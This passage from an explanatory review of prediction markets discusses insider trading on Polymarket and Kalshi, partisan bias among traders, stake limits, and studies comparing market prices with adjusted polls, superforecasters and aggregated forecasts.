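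Some of the 1,950 suspected insiders probably had no inside information. Nechepurenko points out that newcomers may place one bet during a major news story and never return, and that some established traders open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. The suspected insiders' trades predicted outcomes, but partly because an account had to win to be on the list. Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir used a different set of warning signs and estimated suspicious profits of $143 million on Polymarket, but their set also included profitability.

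A trader's history can also change how a bet looks. After the *New York Times* raised questions about a Polymarket trader's winning bets on the 2026 Senate elections, Abrams (2026) reported in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* that the trader's other bets suggested innocent explanations.

Inside information may matter much more in some subjects than in others. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time. Longshots that win this often are priced far too low, the reverse of the usual bias. However, a single surprise such as Maduro's capture can produce many winning bets at once, so the figure may depend on a handful of events.

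### Why Kalshi's makers profit from informed opponents' markets

Makers are particularly vulnerable to inside information because anyone who knows better can accept their standing offers. In the usual theory of market making, a maker buys and sells in quick succession and earns the spread, which has to be wide enough to cover losses to informed traders. Bartlett and O'Hara found that Kalshi's makers typically hold their contracts until settlement instead. When they trade with someone better informed, they therefore lose the full difference between the price and the $0 or $1 payout, and a spread of a few cents covers only a fraction of that loss.

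Informed trades moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in those about broad quantities such as inflation, but spreads were only slightly wider. Makers in the single-name markets gained 16.34 cents on average when they won and lost 23.13 cents when they lost, so they would have lost 3.4 cents per contract if they had won half the time. They profited only because over-optimistic buyers of "yes" let them win much more often than that, and these buyers' losses in effect covered the makers' losses to informed traders.

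*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) reports a similar pattern on Polymarket. Over about one day of trading in five-minute bitcoin contracts, regular makers received 91.4% of their profit at settlement and less than 9% from buying and selling before it. Kalshi has said that big institutional makers account for about 5% of matched bids on its exchange, and that more than 2,000 smaller makers supply the rest.

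If competition removed the optimists' error completely, makers would have to widen their spreads or leave the markets where inside information is most common. Some overpricing may therefore be necessary for makers to keep offering contracts in those markets at their current spreads. Suppose an event has a 3% chance, judging by public information. Ordinary people buy 100 contracts, and insiders buy another 50 only if the event is going to happen. On average, the seller sells 101.5 contracts and pays out $4.50, so must charge about 4.4 cents per contract to break even.

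Ordinary buyers in this example lose 32% of their money, although the seller makes nothing. The insiders gain what the ordinary buyers lose, so buyers as a group break even. Sellers who raise prices to protect themselves against insiders can therefore make longshots look overpriced when researchers count each contract equally. This pricing can't by itself explain a loss across all the dollars buyers spent, such as the one on Polymarket, because that calculation includes the insiders' winnings.

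### Politics and prices on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf studied anonymous records of Kalshi's election markets from the last month of the 2024 campaign. Critics had argued that the high price of Donald Trump's contracts reflected the politics of unrepresentative traders. The traders were unrepresentative, as 86% were men and half were under 30. But most of their money came from Democratic areas, with home zip codes that voted 28% Republican on average when weighted by volume, and 60% of the money went on Republican positions.

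The records don't include how anyone voted, so Crane and Strumpf used the vote in each trader's zip code. They counted a trader from a zip code that voted 80% for Trump as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. They then took the share of their money that "Republicans" put on Republican positions and subtracted the same share for "Democrats".

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of volume | Partisan gap | Return after fees |
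|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 6.8 points | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | 6.9 points | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 4.5 points | −9.5% |
| Over 100 | 5.3% | 93.3% | −0.2 points | +1.0% |

Most zip codes contain supporters of both parties, so this method understates the differences between individuals. In a comparison limited to zip codes where one party won more than three-quarters of the vote, the gap was 31 points among people who traded once, 37 points among those who traded two to ten times, and still close to zero among those with more than 100 trades.

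Practice alone doesn't seem to have removed the bias. Among traders with more than 100 trades, those who mainly backed one side still had a gap of about 20 points in the most partisan zip codes. The gap disappeared for the group as a whole because four-fifths of its volume came from people who bought substantial amounts of both sides. They traded more on the price than on who would win, and their positions didn't follow their local politics.

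It is harder to show that these traders made the price correct. Crane and Strumpf report that people with more than 5,000 trades paid an average of 51.8 cents per contract and won 50.8% of the time, but these two averages can be close even when prices are wrong. Someone who buys equal numbers of Trump contracts at 60 cents and Harris contracts at 40 pays 50 cents on average and wins half the time, even if Trump's true chance was 80%. The returns in the table also depend on one result. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris in the main presidential market, and they would have done much better had she won. Some may also have stopped after one trade because they lost.

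Kalshi's price also closely followed prices on other exchanges, so its traders may have copied a good forecast instead of producing one. The study therefore shows that local politics didn't distort the price through the most active traders, but it doesn't show where the price came from. Crane and Strumpf cite another 2026 study that gives better evidence about political bias because it covers many elections instead of one. In it, Zitzewitz examined election betting from 1880 to 2025 and found no evidence that contracts on either left-leaning or right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

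### Limits on how much people can stake

PredictIt, a small American exchange, limited each trader to $850 per contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans placed 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%. Crane and Strumpf attribute the size of this gap to the limit, which prevents profit-seeking traders from outweighing everyone else. If 100 partisans have $500 each and one well-informed trader has $1 million, the informed trader accounts for 95% of the money in a market without a limit, but less than 2% with the $850 limit.

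The comparison with Kalshi fits this explanation but can't isolate the effect of the limit. Only 239 of the 962 PredictIt traders were registered with a major party. The study also measured PredictIt traders' politics by their own registrations, which are more precise than the vote in a zip code. In the final month of the 2024 campaign, PredictIt's average price for Trump was 53 cents, compared with 57 to 60 on markets without such limits, which also fits the explanation. But the Iowa market's prices were accurate even though its limit was lower still, at $500. A limit may matter less when many unbiased traders take part.

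According to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*, traditional sportsbooks frequently limit or ban customers who keep winning, while Polymarket does not. Sportsbooks therefore often restrict the people who could correct their odds.

### Personal goals on Manifold

Even with no limit on stakes, traders can correct a price only if some of them have a better estimate. Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures often lacked such a trader, and their final prices were too optimistic. Chen and colleagues found that this optimism was absent when the markets opened but appeared within a day of trading, even when the person concerned never traded. It was largest in the week before closing.

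On Manifold, observers moved prices 3.6 points further towards "yes" on the first day in markets about someone's plans than in markets about outside events. Laboratory studies had suggested that observers would instead correct the error, because they are usually less optimistic about someone's plans than that person is. Observers who had interacted with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side.

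A trader can profit by betting against longshots, knowing only that they are usually overpriced. That kind of general knowledge was much less useful in the personal markets. When Chen and colleagues corrected prices for the optimism in earlier markets, later forecasts improved by only 1.5%. The main problem was that prices didn't distinguish the people who would reach their goals from those who wouldn't.

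## Markets compared with polls, experts and other ways of pooling forecasts

A market price can be accurate because trading corrects people's errors, or simply because it combines many opinions. In the second case, a survey might do just as well if its answers were combined sensibly. Researchers have tested this by comparing prices with other forecasts of the same events. Prices are usually more accurate than raw polls and plain averages, but often lose that advantage once researchers adjust the polls or averages for known biases.

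### Iowa prices and raw polls

The early case for markets relied heavily on the Iowa Electronic Markets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz reported that in the week before the presidential elections of 1988 to 2000, Iowa prices missed the main parties' vote shares by an average of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for the final Gallup polls. This is weak evidence that markets are more accurate, because the difference is only 0.6 points and the sample is four elections.

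Berg, Nelson and Rietz, who are directors of the Iowa markets, extended the comparison to whole campaigns in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (2008). They compared 964 national polls from 1988 to 2004 with the market price on each poll's last day of interviews. The price was closer to the election result 74% of the time. The average error was 1.82 points for prices and 3.37 for polls. More than 100 days before an election, the average errors were 2.65 and 4.49 points.

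These prices come from contracts that paid in proportion to a candidate's vote share, so they don't show whether binary contracts on likely losers were overpriced.

### Adjusting the polls

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, objected that raw polls are the wrong benchmark for markets. A poll in May measures how people would vote that day, while a trader is forecasting the November result. Early leads usually shrink, so a forecaster can improve on a raw poll without a market by adjusting for this.

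Erikson and Wlezien used polls and results going back to 1952 to estimate, for each of the 200 days before an election, how much of a poll lead tends to last. For each forecast, they used only earlier elections, and they adjusted for the tendency of early polls to understate support for the party in power. Slightly less than 40% of a lead lasted from 200 days out, and about 80% lasted from the eve of the election. If a candidate has 60% in a poll and 40% of the lead lasts, the forecast is 50 + 0.4 × 10, or 54%.

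After these adjustments, the latest polls missed the result by 2.13 points on average, compared with 2.41 for Iowa prices and 4.46 for raw polls. Averaging a week of adjusted polls reduced the error to 1.7 points. The Iowa error is larger here than in Berg and colleagues' study mainly because Erikson and Wlezien counted every day equally. Of the 964 polls in Berg and colleagues' study, 62% came from 2000 and 2004, when Iowa prices were unusually accurate.

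Berg and colleagues argued for using raw polls because many questions have no long record for estimating an adjustment, forecasters disagree about the best method, and the public sees the raw numbers. This defence is fair for questions about a new product or a civil war, but weaker for presidential elections, which have decades of polls.

The adjusted polls outperformed Iowa's binary contracts on who would win the popular vote by a much larger margin. To get a probability of winning, Erikson and Wlezien combined each forecast of the vote with the typical size of past errors. Suppose the forecast is 54% and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate loses only if the forecast is more than one standard deviation too high, so the chance of winning is 84%. Someone who thinks the standard deviation is 8 points would put the chance at 69%, and would pay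 up to 31 cents for a contract on the opponent when it is worth 16 cents. Erikson and Wlezien concluded that Iowa's traders made this kind of mistake by expecting more surprises than campaigns usually bring.

The table shows the average gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the incumbent party won the popular vote and 0 if it lost.

| Election | Iowa price | Probability from adjusted polls |
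|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 1996 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 2000 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 2004 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

In 1996, a contract on Bill Clinton cost about 71 cents on average, while the adjusted polls implied a 92% chance that he would win. Across all four elections, the polls gave the better probability on 87% of days. More than 90 days before an election, prices stayed around 50 cents almost regardless of the polls. Buying whichever contract was underpriced relative to the polls each day would have earned 15%.

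However, all those days come from just four elections. A method that overestimated the leading candidate's chances would also have scored well as long as leaders kept winning. Iowa's $500 limit may also have discouraged the traders best able to correct its prices.

Iowa's vote-share prices contained little information that the polls did not. When the prices differed from the weekly average of adjusted polls, the result was on the market's side of that average 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) later found, in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better before opinion polls existed than afterwards. This is puzzling if markets absorb all the available information, since polls could only have added to it, though the elections themselves may have become harder to predict.

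### Adjusting the prices as well

Erikson and Wlezien corrected the polls for their biases but not the prices. Rothschild (2009), in *Forecasting Elections*, corrected both. He followed 74 races in 2008, made up of the presidential contests in 50 states and 24 Senate elections, over the last 130 days of the campaign. For the prices, which came from Intrade, he used a formula that Andrew Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz had estimated from presidential markets between 1880 and 2004:

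corrected probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A price of 20 cents corresponds to −0.84. Multiplying by 1.64 gives −1.38, and 8.4% of the curve lies below that point, so the formula gives a probability of 8.4%. In the example above, using the formula is equivalent to assuming that traders think the typical surprise is 1.64 times as large as it is. At 20 cents, it is equivalent to a calibration slope of about 1.7, close to the slope that Page and Clemen's estimates imply for political contracts on Intrade.

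Intrade's uncorrected prices were slightly less accurate than the probabilities that Nate Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, derived from adjusted polls. The corrected prices were more accurate, mainly early in the campaign and in races that were still uncertain. In the Senate races, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rothschild also tested whether each forecast contained information that the other lacked. Intrade's prices did, but in most tests he could not rule out that the polls added nothing.

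Intrade's traders therefore seem to have had good information, but readers needed a formula from outside the market to turn the prices into accurate probabilities. It is hard to know how strong that correction should be. In 2008, a factor of 2.72 would have worked best, rather than 1.64, and it turns a price of 20 cents into a probability of 1.1% instead of 8.4%. One year of results isn't enough to choose the factor, because a single national swing affected many of the 74 races. FiveThirtyEight's forecasts were also too close to 50%. Only 7% of the candidates it gave an 80% to 90% chance lost, when about 15% should have.

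### The 2024 presidential election

On the eve of the 2024 election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump about a 55% chance of winning and Kalshi about 52%, while a New York Times poll had Kamala Harris narrowly ahead. Gomez-Cram takes Trump's victory as a sign that markets combined scattered information more accurately.

The result is very weak evidence for that. A forecast of 55% gets a Brier score of 0.20 if the event happens, and a forecast of 48% gets 0.27. Suppose the market gave 55% in every close election, a rival forecaster always gave 48%, and 55% was the right probability. It would take about 235 elections, on average, for the results to favour the market by 10 to 1. A narrow poll lead would also imply a chance close to 50% after the kind of adjustment that Erikson and Wlezien made.

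A better test would compare prices and polls across many races. It would also need to correct the prices, because Le's data show that political contracts on Kalshi were still priced much too close to 50% up to the end of 2025.

### A randomised trial

People who trade on elections may know more than people who answer surveys. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and seven colleagues addressed this difference by randomly assigning more than 2,400 volunteers either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. The volunteers forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence.

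Traders competed on their earnings, and the forecasters who stated probabilities competed on their Brier scores. Some of these forecasters worked alone. Others worked in teams of up to 15, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the teams' forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the average for compression. Atanasov writes in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction* that this reduced errors by 10% to 20%. The advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

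A market also gives more influence to people with good records, because they have more money to trade with. The statisticians could use other signs of skill before that skill had earned anyone money, such as the accurate forecasters' habit of revising their probabilities often and in small steps. About 20 questions were enough to establish a useful track record. People who considered themselves experts on a topic were not reliably more accurate than those who gave themselves modest ratings. This is a problem for markets, where traders have to judge their own advantage to decide how much to stake.

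The trial does not show that stating probabilities is in itself better than trading. *Research Summary: Prediction Polling* notes that none of the traders worked in teams, and reports that teamwork improved accuracy by about 10% in the same project. Teamwork could therefore account for much of the winning margin. The trial also compared adjusted forecasts with unadjusted prices, an imbalance much like the one Rothschild set out to correct in the election studies.

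### Why averages are too close to 50%

Averaging forecasts tends to compress them, even when each forecast is reasonable. Jonathan Baron and four colleagues gave two reasons in a 2014 paper.

One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. One person overstates the odds by a factor of four and says 98.7%, while another understates them by a factor of four and says 82.6%. Their errors are the same size in log-odds, but the average of the two forecasts is 90.7%, because there is much more room for error below 95% than above it.

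Averaging also fails to combine the different things people know. Suppose an event seems equally likely to happen or not, and two people each receive an independent clue that is right 70% of the time. If both clues suggest that the event will happen, each person forecasts 70%, so the average is also 70%. Someone who had both clues would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and forecast 84.5%.

Baron and colleagues repaired the average, p, with a formula that pushes it outward:

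adjusted forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

If a is 2, an average of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, the same probability that someone with both clues would give. The formula multiplies the log-odds of the average by a, so the best value of a is the calibration slope of the unadjusted average.

The right value of a depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If the two people had received the same clue, 70% would have been right and the adjustment would have made the forecast too high. If five people had received five independent clues, all pointing the same way, a would have to be 5.

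How much an average needs adjusting also depends on how confident people are. If two people with separate clues had overreacted and said 84.5% each, their average would have been right. But if three people had done so, each with a separate clue, the right answer would have been 92.7% and their average would have been too low. A crowd of overconfident people can therefore produce an average that is too close to 50%, which helps to reconcile the questionnaires on confidence with the prices on political exchanges.

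A poor choice of a is most harmful when probabilities are very low or very high. With a = 2, an average forecast of 8% becomes 0.75%. If the true chance is 5%, someone who trusts the adjusted figure and sells the contract at 3 cents will lose 2 cents on average.

Market prices are compressed in the same way to the extent that they equal the traders' mean belief, weighted by wealth. Trading can remove the compression if people learn from one another's offers, as they did in some of Plott and Sunder's laboratory markets. It can also do so if some traders know that prices are compressed and have enough money to trade on that knowledge.

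### What the traders themselves believed

In the tournament's third year, 535 traders had to state the probability of an event before they could place an order on it. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) compared market prices with these traders' stated beliefs. The 113 yes-or-no questions they studied, such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume by a certain date, stayed open for an average of 102 days.

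The traders earned nothing for giving accurate probabilities, but they seem to have taken the task seriously. Only 16% of their orders would have lost money on average if their own stated probabilities had been right. The table shows how each adjustment changed the Brier score. The published scores are twice those in the table because they add the squared errors for "yes" and "no".

| Forecast | Brier score |
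|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1135 |
| Average of all stated beliefs | 0.1415 |
| Average of the most recent 20% | 0.1245 |
| The same, weighted by past accuracy | 0.1085 |
| The same, pushed outward with a = 2 | 0.1050 |
| Average of the market price and the adjusted beliefs | 0.1050 |

About 60% of the market's lead over the plain average comes from old opinions in the average. Traders act on news as it arrives, whereas an average of every answer since the question opened still includes what people thought months ago. Giving more weight to accurate people then made the combined stated beliefs more accurate than the market price. Moving the average closer to 0% or 100% helped only a little more, though even a large proportional improvement on longshots would hardly change the Brier score.

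In the end, the adjusted beliefs were more accurate than prices, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Averaging the two was reliably more accurate than using prices alone, and did better on 85% of the questions. Dana and colleagues concluded that the traders had useful information that their trading had not put into the price. Part of the improvement may simply come from averaging two imperfect measures of the same person's opinion, which cancels some of the error.

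The adjusted beliefs did better than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.116 against 0.1355 (lower is better). In the second half, prices were slightly ahead, with 0.0925 against 0.0955. Prices also did relatively poorly when the spread was wide.

Most of the early difference came from discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, rather than calibration. But early prices were also badly calibrated. Only about a quarter of events priced between 41 and 50 cents happened. Later, the adjusted beliefs became slightly overconfident, probably because people had by then seen much of the same news, so their average needed less adjustment toward 0% or 100%.

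### Real money and play money

Traders in the third year received a $250 gift card if they took part in at least 25 questions. Apart from that, they competed for a place on a leaderboard. Atanasov acknowledges that thousands of people trading for substantial sums might have done better.

Other evidence suggests that accuracy depends less on real money than one might expect. In *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (2004), Emile Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and two colleagues compared prices for American football games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. The two sites were about equally accurate. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but Google's internal markets also became accurate when the only reward was a raffle.

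Play money even has an advantage in theory. If a price is the average of traders' beliefs weighted by their wealth, the weights on a real-money exchange partly reflect salaries and inheritances. On a play-money site where everyone starts with the same balance, traders gain influence only by trading well. But few people will spend a week researching a question to win tokens.

Accuracy doesn't seem to require very high trading volume. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, analysed 1,141 markets and about a million trades on that exchange since 2014. When he grouped prices into ranges of five percentage points, they differed from how often the events happened by less than one point on average. This is the company's own report, and exchanges that list different questions are hard to compare. An average error below one point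 could also hide a large bias in the prices of longshots.

### Experts, fans and simple models

When everyone has much the same information, the choice of method may make little difference. In 2002 and 2003, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank opened markets on economic statistics, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared the prices with the average forecast of about 50 professionals. For monthly changes in US employment, the average error was 72,200 jobs for the market and 71,100 for the professionals. The employment comparison covered only 16 monthly figures, but the results for retail sales and business confidence were similarly close.

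Sharad Goel and three colleagues (2010) reached the same conclusion in *Prediction Without Markets*, which studied several thousand sporting events and films. The Las Vegas betting market predicted the scores of professional football games only 3% more accurately than a three-parameter statistical model, and only 1% more accurately than a poll of fans. Dana and colleagues point out that football fans see betting odds all the time, so their opinions may be partly based on the market's forecast.

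A small group chosen for past accuracy may do better than a market. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* compared Polymarket with the company's "superforecasters" on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 and Polymarket 0.159 (lower is better). The superforecasters were more accurate on 76% of days. Good Judgment has an interest in this result, and the daily forecasts were not independent because many concerned the same decision.

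### Company earnings

In a newer comparison, markets seem to have clearly outperformed experts. In September 2025, Polymarket began listing contracts on whether a company's quarterly earnings would beat the average forecast of stock analysts. *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines the first 299. It counts a price above 50 cents as a prediction that the company would beat the forecast. By that measure, prices on the day before the announcement were right 77% of the time, or 78% in Gómez-Cram's later summary. Analysts' forecasts issued after the contracts opened were right 62% of the time.

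But 74% of the companies beat the forecast, so someone who always predicted "beat" would have been right that often without knowing anything about the companies. The market was right on only about nine more contracts than that rule. A week before the announcement, prices were right 68% of the time, less often than the rule would have been.

The rule works because analysts' forecasts are known to be too low. Researchers often suggest that analysts keep them low to please company managers, who like to announce that they have exceeded expectations. Comparing markets with analysts' unadjusted forecasts therefore has the same flaw as comparing them with raw polls.

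The prices do seem to contain information that analysts' forecasts lack. When Gómez-Cram and colleagues measured earnings surprises against the analysts' forecasts, the surprises explained 3.6% of the variation in how share prices reacted. Adding a measure based on the contracts raised this to 5.8%. The average price on the day before, 71 cents, was also close to the true frequency. But counting correct predictions can't show whether longshots were overpriced, because a contract at 5 cents and one at 45 both count as predictions that the company will miss the forecast.
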